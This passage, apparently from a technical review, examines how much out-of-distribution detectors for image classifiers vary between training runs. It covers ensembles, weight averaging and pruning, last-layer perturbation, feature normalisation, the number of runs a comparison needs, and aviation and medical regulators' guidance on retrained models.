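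An ensemble of four networks takes four times the training and roughly four times the computation for each new input. A single larger network may be a better use of that computation. Three ResNet-18s have about as many weights as one WideResNet-28-10 (33.5 million against 36.5 million). On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the energy score's FPR95 was far worse for the three averaged ResNets than for the WideResNet (65.98% against 25.36%), though it varied less (a standard deviation of 7.65 points against 11.32).

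Summers and Dinneen tested snapshot ensembles, which need only one training run. The method raises and lowers the learning rate in cycles and saves a copy of the network each time the rate reaches zero. With five cycles in 500 epochs, the standard deviation of accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.26 to 0.19 percentage points, the same as for an ensemble of two independently trained networks, and the share of images on which two runs disagreed fell from 10.7% to 6.1%. Also averaging predictions over flipped and cropped copies of each test image reduced disagreement to 4.6%. On ImageNet, snapshots reduced disagreement but not the spread of accuracy. These results are for in-distribution images, and snapshots from one run may help out-of-distribution detection less than independent networks do.

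### Weight averaging and pruning

Cheng and colleagues average the weights of successive checkpoints instead, which leaves a single network to run. From epoch t₀ onwards they keep a running average θ̄:

θ̄ₜ₊₁ = τ · θ̄ₜ + (1 − τ) · θₜ₊₁, with τ = (t − t₀)/(t − t₀ + 1)

Because τ takes the values 0, 1/2, 2/3 and so on, this average gives every checkpoint since t₀ the same weight. The paper calls it an exponential moving average, but that would favour recent checkpoints.

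This averaging rule almost guarantees a smoother curve within a run. The fiftieth checkpoint moves the average by only a fiftieth of the distance between them, so neighbouring averages are nearly the same network. Cheng and colleagues' curves became much steadier for MSP, ODIN and energy, and the averaged network also had a wider optimum in their perturbation plots. Steadier curves make it easier to pick a final checkpoint, but the averaged network still showed the decline in the middle of training.

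They use pruning against the decline. Their full method, Average of Pruning, starts by training the network briefly and saving its weights. It then repeats three steps:

1. Train the network to the end.
2. Set the smallest 20% of the remaining weights to zero permanently.
3. Return the other weights to their saved early values.

Nine rounds of pruning leave about 13% of the weights (0.8⁹). The method then trains this sparse network once more with weight averaging. Averaging adds almost no computation, but the pruning rounds bring the total to about ten full training runs, more than an ensemble of four networks requires. The advantage over an ensemble is that only one network has to process each input after training.

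The table shows the nearest-neighbour detector before and after, with five runs each and results averaged over six OOD datasets.

| Training data and network | AUROC before | AUROC after | FPR95 before | FPR95 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.39 ± 0.27 | 95.04 ± 0.17 | 34.42 ± 0.58 | 25.30 ± 1.63 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 94.40 ± 0.14 | 95.89 ± 0.03 | 32.74 ± 0.82 | 23.95 ± 0.08 |
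| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 80.43 ± 0.88 | 84.36 ± 0.71 | 69.72 ± 1.84 | 58.01 ± 1.08 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 80.50 ± 0.56 | 83.61 ± 0.30 | 69.68 ± 0.91 | 63.04 ± 1.06 |

The average improved in every row by much more than chance would explain, but the spread did not always shrink. For FPR95 on CIFAR-10, it fell to a tenth for the WideResNet and nearly tripled for the ResNet-18. If the results are Gaussian, chance alone would produce a change as large as the WideResNet's about 0.05% of the time, and one as large as the ResNet-18's about 7% of the time. The ResNet-18 figure is also suspect, because the paper prints the same 25.3 ± 1.63 for a different detector, ViM, on the same networks.

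The results are more favourable for AUROC, whose standard deviation fell in all four rows and in all four corresponding comparisons for ViM. But the two detectors share their networks, so there are only four independent comparisons, and the standard deviation could fall in all four by chance as often as once in 16 times.

These results don't separate the effects of pruning and weight averaging on the spread between runs, because the comparison omits weight averaging alone and reports no standard deviations. Most of the gain in average AUROC comes from pruning. With MSP on the ResNet-18, pruning alone raised AUROC from 91.63% to 92.94%, and adding weight averaging raised it to 93.32%. On the WideResNet, the figures were 91.24%, 93.43% and 93.99%. On ImageNet, where Cheng and colleagues pruned only once, the energy score's AUROC rose by between 0.1 and 1.1 points, again without standard deviations.

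Pruning during a single training run may take less compute. GraNet, which works this way, reached 93.14% on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 after removing 60% of the weights, but lost about 0.4 points of accuracy.

### Perturbing the last layer on purpose

Small random changes to a network's weights can damage detection, but Granz, Heurich and Landgraf (2024), in *WeiPer*, use large ones to improve it. They leave the trained network alone and make r altered copies of its last layer. Each class's weight vector w becomes

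w̃ = w + δ · ‖w‖ · η/‖η‖

where η is a random Gaussian vector and δ sets the size of the change relative to w. The simplest version of the score computes MSP with each altered layer and averages the r results.

These changes are much larger than those in the earlier experiments. The best δ for MSP was about 4, so the random part is four times as long as the original weights and turns each weight vector by about 76 degrees. The classes remain distinguishable because a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the features. With 512 features, the random part typically adds only about 4/√512 ≈ 0.18 times ‖w‖ · ‖h(x)‖ to a logit. The random part also gives the score information from directions in feature space that the original last layer ignores.

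Granz and colleagues also propose a fuller score that compares a histogram of the input's features and altered logits with the average histogram of the training data. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, near-OOD AUROC was 76.02% for ordinary MSP, 77.68% for the simple version and 80.05% for the fuller one. On a vision transformer, the fuller score did worse than plain nearest neighbour on far-OOD data (90.32% against 90.81%).

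*WeiPer* reduces the variation that its own random weight changes introduce. With more altered copies, the median AUROC rose and the variation between random draws of η fell. In the rough model, r copies shrink σ_c² to about σ_c²/r. But all the copies use the same features h(x), so averaging over them can't cancel differences between one trained network and another. The ImageNet tests used one ResNet-50 and one transformer, so they don't measure variation between training seeds. *Advancing Out-of-Distribution Detection via Local Neuroplasticity* tested another detector and found that the detector's own seed mattered far less than the classifier's, which suggests that σ_c is the smallest source of variation. The evidence for *WeiPer* therefore supports a better average on convolutional networks, but the method needs extra memory, and its fuller score has six settings to tune.

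### Normalising features during training

Feature normalisation has the best evidence for reducing the spread between runs. It scales each feature vector to length one before the last layer, so the network can classify only by the vector's direction. *Inducing Early Neural Collapse in Deep Neural Networks for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), an early version of the 2022 paper by Haas, Yolland and Rabus, tested this with 15 random initialisations per setting. The detector fits a separate Gaussian to the features of each CIFAR-10 class and uses the combined density as its score. This is similar to the Mahalanobis detector, except that the classes do not share a covariance matrix. The table gives AUROC in per cent.

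| Network | Normalised | Epochs | SVHN, mean | SVHN, worst to best | CIFAR-100, mean | CIFAR-100, worst to best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | No | 60 | 91.2 ± 3.5 | 84.8–95.3 | 82.4 ± 1.4 | 79.6–84.5 |
| ResNet-18 | No | 350 | 91.5 ± 1.8 | 87.7–94.9 | 87.5 ± 0.8 | 86.1–88.5 |
| ResNet-18 | Yes | 60 | 93.8 ± 1.0 | 92.4–96.1 | 88.1 ± 0.2 | 87.8–88.6 |
| ResNet-50 | No | 100 | 94.4 ± 2.9 | 86.9–98.0 | 83.7 ± 2.2 | 79.4–86.6 |
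| ResNet-50 | No | 350 | 95.5 ± 2.6 | 90.3–98.7 | 87.1 ± 1.8 | 81.7–89.1 |
| ResNet-50 | Yes | 100 | 94.5 ± 0.7 | 92.7–95.5 | 89.4 ± 0.1 | 89.2–89.6 |

The fairest comparison is with the 350-epoch networks, because the short runs without normalisation hadn't finished learning and were two to three points less accurate. The standard deviation still fell in all four cases. With 15 runs, each standard deviation has a relative error of about 19%, so chance can't explain a fall from 2.6 to 0.7 points, let alone from 1.8 to 0.1. The ceiling on AUROC can't explain the falls either, since the near-OOD averages stayed below 90%.

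On SVHN, normalisation lowered ResNet-50's average by a point and its best run by more than three points, but raised its worst run from 90.3% to 92.7%. Reliability and peak performance therefore need to be treated as separate aims. An engineer who can do only one training run might well choose the method, even though a researcher competing for the highest published score might reject it.

These networks also contained other changes meant to help detection, such as a limit on how strongly each layer can amplify its input. Normalisation helped less in plain ResNet-18s trained for 60 epochs, where it raised the worst SVHN result from 85.5% to 89.4% and narrowed the range from 8.4 to 5.7 points. All the results come from one detector and one training set. They give little evidence about the spread of MSP or energy, and they include no comparison of how smooth the curves are within a run.

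It isn't clear that normalisation works by hastening neural collapse, although the paper's title implies that it does. To test this, the researchers took 15 ordinary networks at epoch 50 and continued training them directly on measures of collapse. Average AUROC rose by 3.8 points in two epochs, compared with 0.8 in a control group. But after five epochs nearly all the networks were getting worse, and no measure of collapse correlated directly with AUROC. Harun and colleagues found that stronger collapse makes features less useful for new data and tasks.

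Later work on normalisation has mostly pursued a better average. In their 2023 follow-up, Haas and colleagues normalise features in training but use the original length ‖h(x)‖ as the score. Once the loss depends only on direction, its gradient g is perpendicular to h. If a training step of size γ acted on h directly, the new length would be

√(‖h‖² + γ²‖g‖²)

which can only be longer than before. They argue that length therefore records how much training has adjusted the network to features like these, and so how familiar an input is. A ResNet-18 reached an AUROC of 97.4% on SVHN and 88.7% on CIFAR-100 after 60 epochs. Their main comparison lists single values, so it can't show whether the new score keeps the small spread of the 2022 results. *T2FNorm* (2024) also normalises features only in training, and reports that this improves several post-hoc detectors without loss of accuracy.

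*Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization*, published in 2026, starts from a related method that normalises the logits. It finds that this normalisation makes features collapse, and adds a loss term that accounts for distances between features. It again reports better detection across many post-hoc detectors and better calibration.

### Recent results that include the spread

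Some 2026 papers measure variation between seeds, but for anomaly detection, a related problem where the aim is to find abnormal examples rather than unknown classes. *Renormaly* (2026) recalibrates an existing detector of visual defects when conditions change, and reports standard deviations below 0.4 points over five seeds. A small spread after recalibration doesn't show that recalibration reduced it. If the seeds changed only the recalibration and not the underlying network, the reported spread also excludes the largest source of variation in the classifier studies.

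*What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?* (2026) tests whether the best epoch from one training run can be reused in another, which could help when detection peaks before the end of training. Its detectors look for abnormal graphs, such as unusual molecules. Choosing the best epoch of a run by its test results improved performance by an average of 5.32 points over the last epoch. Applying that epoch to a run with another seed kept 2.55 points of the gain, or about half, with an uncertainty range of 1.16 to 4.02 points. For two of the detectors, SIGNET and GOOD-D, the reused epoch performed worse than the last one.

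## What a reliability claim about a detector must show

Someone who calls a detector reliable could mean any of four things. Let F(D, θ, Q) be the FPR95 of detector D on a network with weights θ, measured with OOD data Q. Suppose an engineer can tolerate an FPR95 of at most 10%.

| Claim | What it says about F |
|---|---|
| This detector works on this fixed network | F(D, θ₀, Q) ≤ 10% for one known set of weights θ₀ |
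| This method works on networks trained this way | F(D, θ, Q) ≤ 10% for most networks θ that the recipe produces |
| Method A beats method B | F(A, θ, Q) is lower than F(B, θ, Q) on average over such networks |
| The detector will still work after retraining | F(D, θ₁, Q) ≤ 10% for a network θ₁ that does not exist yet |

An engineer can check the claim about a fixed network by testing that network. The other three claims are about networks that nobody has tested or, in most cases, even trained.

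### From sensitivity to unreliability

Szyc and colleagues conclude from their experiments that currently reported OOD results "should be considered unreliable". Their argument has five premises:

1. A post-hoc detector's success depends on how the network scores kinds of input it never saw in training.
2. Accuracy and other measurements on ID data do not determine those scores.
3. Ordinary changes, such as a new seed or a different final epoch, alter them.
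4. The effect on detection is often as large as the differences from which researchers draw conclusions.
5. Researchers usually test a detector on one network or a handful.

It follows that their results may not hold for other networks trained in much the same way.

The evidence for the first three premises is strong. The fourth is the weakest, because the typical spread between seeds ranges from a fraction of a point of AUROC to 15 points. How much sensitivity matters also depends on the requirement. If AUROC averages 95% with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and the application needs 90%, a failure would be rare. The same spread would be too large to support a claim that one detector beats another by half a point.

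Variation between training runs does not undermine a result for the network that was actually tested, but it can undermine claims about other networks. For a claim about a training recipe, the spread across runs must be small compared with the gap between the detector's performance and the requirement. For a comparison of two detectors, the difference between them must be stable across runs. A claim about retraining depends on both the old network and the new one. If the runs are independent and the run-to-run standard deviation is σ, the change in performance after retraining has a standard deviation of √2·σ.

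### A deployed network has one set of weights

An engineer might reply that a camera in a factory runs one network, and that the networks other seeds would have produced are irrelevant. This is right as far as it goes. With the weights fixed, the only sampling error comes from the test images. If the true rate of false acceptance is p, a test with n OOD images measures it with a standard deviation of

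√(p(1 − p)/n)

which is 0.3 points for a rate of 10% and 10,000 images. If the detector accepts none of 3,000 images, the engineer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.1%.

Both calculations assume that future OOD inputs will resemble the test images, but nobody knows what those inputs will be. On a single network, a Mahalanobis detector wrongly accepted 9% of street numbers and 84% of scenes. It is also hard to guess which inputs will be difficult to detect. Kirchheim and colleagues trained networks on some of the CIFAR-100 classes with 1,000 seeds and tested MSP on the remaining classes, on street numbers and on random noise. Noise tended to be harder to detect than the held-out photographs, even though it looks nothing like a photograph, so testing on images similar to the training data doesn't give a worst case.

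The proportion of OOD inputs is unknown as well. Krumpl and colleagues describe the inputs to a deployed network as a mixture in which a share π is OOD. With the threshold set to accept 95% of ID inputs, the share of flagged inputs that really are OOD is

π(1 − FPR95) / [π(1 − FPR95) + 0.05(1 − π)]

At an FPR95 of 10%, about 95% of alarms are correct if half of all inputs are OOD, but only about 15% are correct if one input in a hundred is OOD. AUROC and FPR95 are the same in both cases because neither depends on π, the fraction of inputs that are OOD.

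A test can support a specific claim, such as "on this network, this detector wrongly accepts 9% of street-number images," but "this detector catches unfamiliar images" is too broad even for a fixed network.

### What a new threshold can and cannot do

A retrained network needs a new threshold λ, which is easy to set. The engineer runs the network on m fresh ID inputs, sorts their scores and places λ so that 5% fall below it. The true acceptance rate for ID inputs will be close to 95%, with a standard deviation of about √(0.05 · 0.95/m). That is 2.2 percentage points for 100 inputs and 0.7 for 1,000. Zhang and colleagues set aside 1,000 CIFAR-10 images for validation.

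The threshold must be set on in-distribution (ID) inputs that the network was not trained on. Training images tend to get higher scores than other ID images, so a threshold based on them would reject too many ID inputs in use. The inputs used to set the threshold must also resemble the ID inputs that the network will receive. Zhang and colleagues also tested detectors with blurred, restyled and resampled images of known classes counted as ID, because these changes don't alter the class. Every detector they tried did much worse on this test, so a threshold set on sharp images is not guaranteed to work for blurry ones.

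Resetting the threshold fully corrects a shift that moves all scores equally, but it can't restore a lost separation between ID and OOD scores. In the two-weight classifier described earlier, the ID points get the same score with either seed, so resetting leaves the threshold unchanged, even though the detector works with one seed and fails with the other.

The earlier table of Gaussian examples shows the same effect with less extreme numbers. Suppose two networks give identical scores to ID inputs and therefore have the same threshold. If the gap between the mean ID and OOD scores is 3.0 in the first network and 1.0 in the second, the first accepts 0.4% of OOD inputs and the second accepts 58.6%. A stricter threshold could reduce the second network's figure to 1%, but the network would then accept only 18% of ID inputs.

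Monitoring how often the detector flags inputs would hardly help. If 1% of inputs are OOD, the detector flags 5.9% of all inputs with the good network and 5.4% with the bad one, and a drop in OOD inputs could cause the same change.

The practical remedy is to run a fixed collection of OOD inputs through every new network. This reveals a loss of detection only for the kinds of input in the collection. The collection also loses its value as a test if someone uses it to tune the detector. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by choosing settings on OOD classes absent from the test sets.

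### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose that method A really is better than method B by Δ points of AUROC, and that each method's results vary between runs with standard deviation σ. Someone trains n networks for A and n others for B, and compares the averages. To find the difference in 80% of such experiments, while accepting a 5% risk of reporting one where none exists, they need about

n = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · σ²/Δ²

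For Δ = 0.9 and σ = 1.5, this gives 44 runs per method, or 88 networks. These values of Δ and σ are realistic, since 0.9 points is a typical lead for the best detector on a benchmark, and the energy score had a standard deviation of 1.52 points on the ResNets of Szyc and colleagues. With five runs per method, the experiment would find the difference only about one time in eight, and would reliably detect only differences of about three points or more.

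Post-hoc detectors allow a much cheaper experiment, because both can run on the same networks. The researcher subtracts one result from the other on each network and analyses the differences. If ρ is the correlation between the two detectors' results, the variance of the difference is

σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρ·σ_A·σ_B

When both detectors are tested on the same networks, a seed that harms both equally does not change the difference between their scores. If that difference has a standard deviation of 0.5 points across seeds, five networks are enough to detect a lead of 0.9 points.

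That figure assumes a correlation of about 0.94, which is plausible for two similar detectors but much less plausible for two that use different parts of the network. With a correlation of 0.5, the experiment needs about 22 networks. With no correlation it needs 44, still half the total for separate networks. For a given number of trained networks, testing both detectors on all of them never makes the comparison less precise than splitting the networks between the detectors.

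Scoring two detectors on the same networks can reveal very small differences between them. On CIFAR-100 images, across the ten ResNets of Szyc and colleagues, the energy score averaged 87.77% and the maximum logit 87.74%, each with a standard deviation of 0.42 points. If each method were tested on separate networks, it would take about 3,000 runs per method to establish a difference of 0.03 points. But energy scored higher on all ten networks, and if the detectors were equally good, one of them would do that in only about one in 500 such experiments. The difference is almost certainly real but far too small to matter, so a paper should report the size of a difference as well as its significance.

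Pairing helps little when one detector is much less stable than the other. On street numbers, MSP led nearest neighbour by an average of 8.9 points. But nearest neighbour varied so much more than MSP that the standard deviation of the difference must be at least 13.8 points, whatever the correlation. The lead is therefore at most 2.05 standard errors, and a test on ten networks requires at least 2.26. Ten runs don't establish which detector is better on average, and a dependable answer would take about 20 networks or more.

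Methods that change the training can't be compared on the same trained networks, and using the same seed for both training recipes doesn't make up for this. Comparisons between losses or augmentations therefore need the larger numbers of trained networks.

### Published margins

In eight benchmark comparisons listed by Szyc and colleagues, the best detector led the second best by 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 1.5 and 2.5 points. These results come from the first version of the OpenOOD benchmark. According to Zhang and colleagues, that version reported only one training run, so the leads could not be compared with the spread between runs.

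Version 1.5 uses three runs for its smaller datasets. The table lists the leading post-hoc detectors and how many runs per method each lead would require if the methods used separate networks.

| Training data, OOD group | Best and second best | Lead | Runs if σ = 0.5 | Runs if σ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near | Nearest neighbour, relative Mahalanobis | 0.84 | 6 | 51 |
| CIFAR-10, far | ViM, nearest neighbour | 0.52 | 15 | 131 |
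| CIFAR-100, near | Maximum logit, energy | 0.14 | about 200 | about 1,800 |
| CIFAR-100, far | Relative Mahalanobis, nearest neighbour | 0.52 | 15 | 131 |
| 200 ImageNet classes, near | Temperature scaling, MSP | 0.35 | 33 | 289 |
| 200 ImageNet classes, far | ASH, nearest neighbour | 0.74 | 8 | 65 |

The spreads that Zhang and colleagues report for these detectors are smaller still, between 0.04 and 0.42 points, so some of the leads may well be real. But three runs give a poor estimate of spread, and the benchmark reports each detector's standard deviation separately. Because all the post-hoc detectors ran on the same three networks, the significance of a lead depends on the standard deviation of the difference between the two detectors, which readers can't calculate from the table. For the first row, it could be anywhere from 0.08 to 0.48 points, and the lead is significant only if that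 standard deviation is below about 0.34. Publishing every detector's result on each network would let readers calculate it without any new runs.

On the full ImageNet dataset, ASH led ReAct by 0.79 points on near-OOD data and 2.07 on far-OOD data. Both results come from a single public ResNet-50. They are useful to the many people who use that network, but they don't show whether ASH would still lead if the network were retrained.

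### The best of ten seeds

If someone trains ten networks and reports only the best, the result will exceed the true average by an expected

σ · ∫ 10x · φ(x) · Φ(x)⁹ dx ≈ 1.54σ

where φ is the standard Gaussian density. With σ = 1.5, this adds 2.3 points, more than seven of the eight leads that Szyc and colleagues list. Even without assuming a Gaussian distribution, one can calculate how misleading the practice is. If two methods are equally good, the best of ten runs of one will beat a single run of the other 10 times out of 11.

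Selection can also mislead unintentionally. A researcher who trains ten variants of a method once each and keeps the one with the highest AUROC benefits from chance in the same way, even if the variants are equivalent. Retraining the chosen variant with new seeds and reporting only those runs removes this advantage.

An engineer can sensibly choose the best of ten networks, because the chosen network is the one that will be used. Its advantage is real on the OOD data used to choose it, apart from a small error due to the choice of test images. But a seed that is good for one OOD dataset may be bad for another, and the advantage applies only to those weights. An engineer who later retrains from scratch with one new seed can expect to lose the same 1.54σ.

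### Predicting the next network

An average over seeds is the right summary for a comparison, but someone who plans to train a single network also needs to know how far its result may be from that average. The ten ResNets of Szyc and colleagues gave MSP an average AUROC of 85.77% on street numbers. If the results are Gaussian, the 95% confidence interval for the true average runs from 85.0% to 86.6%. The 95% prediction interval for the next network's AUROC is more than three times as wide, from 83.2% to 88.4%. Training more networks shrinks the confidence interval towards zero, but the prediction interval stays wide enough to cover the variation between networks.

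Rare failures are harder to rule out. If n networks all meet the requirement, the highest failure rate still compatible with this at 95% confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The limit is 63% for three networks and 26% for ten. It takes 29 successes in a row to bring it below 10%, and 59 to bring it below 5%. A claim that a method "works" on networks trained a certain way therefore needs much more evidence than a claim about its average performance.

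Engineers can make retraining less risky by testing the new network before it goes into use. After training it, they reset the threshold, run the stored OOD collection, and train again if the result is too poor, so they don't have to predict whether the detector will still work. This requires some extra training when a network fails, and it remains uncertain which OOD inputs will turn up in use.

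### Recommendations and their cost

Szyc and colleagues ask researchers to report every relevant detail of training. Their experiments suggest that these details include the exact version of the architecture, the seeds, the stopping rule, the data split and the augmentation. They also call for several runs with confidence intervals, which would improve most published comparisons. However, a confidence interval for the average could make someone who is about to train a single network overconfident.

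Kirchheim and colleagues recommend repeating the whole experiment until the result is sufficiently certain, and testing the differences for significance. The number of runs then depends on how difficult the comparison is, not on habit. But stopping as soon as a test becomes significant can mislead, because each additional test is another chance to find a difference that isn't real. Testing at five equally spaced points, each at a nominal 5% level, raises the overall chance of such an error to about 14%. Researchers should either fix the number of runs in advance or use a stricter significance level for each test.

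Krumpl and colleagues want detectors tested on networks from many training recipes. Testing a hundred seeds of one recipe can't show how a detector will behave with another, and the pairing of network and detector accounts for about a fifth of the variation in their results. They publish each detector's average rank with a 95% confidence interval, which runs from 4.08 to 6.22 for SCALE and from 5.84 to 7.24 for Gram. If these are ordinary intervals for an average, SCALE's rank has a standard deviation of about 4.0 places between networks and Gram's about 2.6, so SCALE ranks better on average but its rank on any particular network is harder to predict.

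With a fixed budget of N networks, one seed for each of N recipes gives the most precise average over recipes. If R is the number of recipes and m the number of seeds for each, the variance of that average is

σ_recipe²/R + σ_seed²/(R·m)

The first term shrinks as R grows, while the second depends only on the total R·m, so Krumpl and colleagues' design, with one network per recipe, is efficient for its purpose. Training a few of the recipes with a second seed would also make it possible to estimate the seed's effect.

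They suggest to practitioners that the top-ranked detectors on established benchmarks are usually a safe choice for networks with standard training. For networks with strong regularisation or elaborate augmentation, they prefer nearest neighbour, Gram or relative Mahalanobis detectors, or a test on the network itself.

The main objection to these requirements is cost. Training one very large model can consume most of a project's budget, in which case the project can't afford to train 44 of them to settle a difference of 0.9 points.

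The objection is weaker for small networks. Kirchheim and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations for each method in about 113 hours on two graphics processors. The objection is also weaker for post-hoc detectors than for training methods, because one set of networks can be used to test any number of detectors. If a laboratory trained and released 20 networks that differed only in seed, later researchers could make paired comparisons without training anything. They would still need new networks occasionally, since detectors could become adapted to the public set, just as some already suit the original ResNet-50 recipe.

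The objection explains why the evidence is missing for the largest models, but the evidence is still missing. A researcher with one network can make a well-supported claim about that network, but a paper's title usually names a method, and a claim about a method needs evidence from more than one network. Smaller models can suggest how large the spread might be, although nobody has established that the spread carries over to larger models.

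### Official guidance on retrained models

Regulators in aviation and medicine already deal with models that change after approval. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, set out its expectations in a 2024 concept paper on machine learning that assists people or works in a team with them. EASA presents the paper as a first set of objectives, not yet as definitive guidance.

One of EASA's objectives is for the applicant to analyse the stability of the learning algorithm. EASA names changes in the training data, random initialisation, the optimisation method and the tuning of settings as possible sources of instability. It therefore comes close to asking for evidence about the training procedure as well as the finished network. A separate objective concerns the stability of the trained model when its inputs fluctuate, for example because of sensor noise. Both objectives use the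 word "stability", but only the first involves retraining.

The anticipated robustness tests include OOD inputs, both for the trained model and for the version that runs on the aircraft or ground system. The second test matters after quantisation because the applicant must also verify that no conversion has harmed the model's required properties. Neither the stability objective nor the robustness tests specify a number of training runs or a maximum acceptable false-acceptance rate.

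EASA also lists which objectives apply again after a change to an approved system.

| Change | Stability of the learning algorithm | OOD tests of the trained model | OOD tests of the installed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New location, such as another airport | Applies again | Applies again | Applies again |
| New function | Applies again | Applies again | Applies again |
| New development software | Applies again | Applies again | Applies again |
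| New hardware or software for running the model | Earlier evidence may count | Earlier evidence may count | Applies again |

The requirement for new development software goes beyond checking accuracy. An applicant who moves to a newer version of the training software would have to examine OOD inputs again, even if the function and operating conditions stayed the same. This fits the experimental evidence that tiny numerical differences can lead to a different network.

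Other objectives address unanticipated inputs. The system should monitor whether its inputs stay within the range and distribution for which its performance holds. The developer should also record data in operation, which can reveal whether the inputs have drifted from the original assumptions and could supply new examples for the stored OOD collection.

Binding rules are still being developed. EASA has proposed detailed specifications on trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) describes them as a first step and says a second proposal, planned for 2026, will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. In a 2026 paper on its approach to AI, EASA says these systems may be sensitive to changes, including model updates, and calls for assurance throughout a system's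 life.

The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) lets a medical device manufacturer describe future modifications in advance, including how it will develop, validate and introduce them, and assess their impact. If the FDA accepts the plan when it reviews the device, the manufacturer can make those modifications without a new submission for each one. The recommendations are not binding. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that some modifications still require a new submission.

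Such a plan could guard against selecting favourable results afterwards, because the manufacturer has to describe the validation before making the change. It could specify the OOD collection, the highest acceptable FPR95 on each part of it, and how many networks the manufacturer may train before choosing one.
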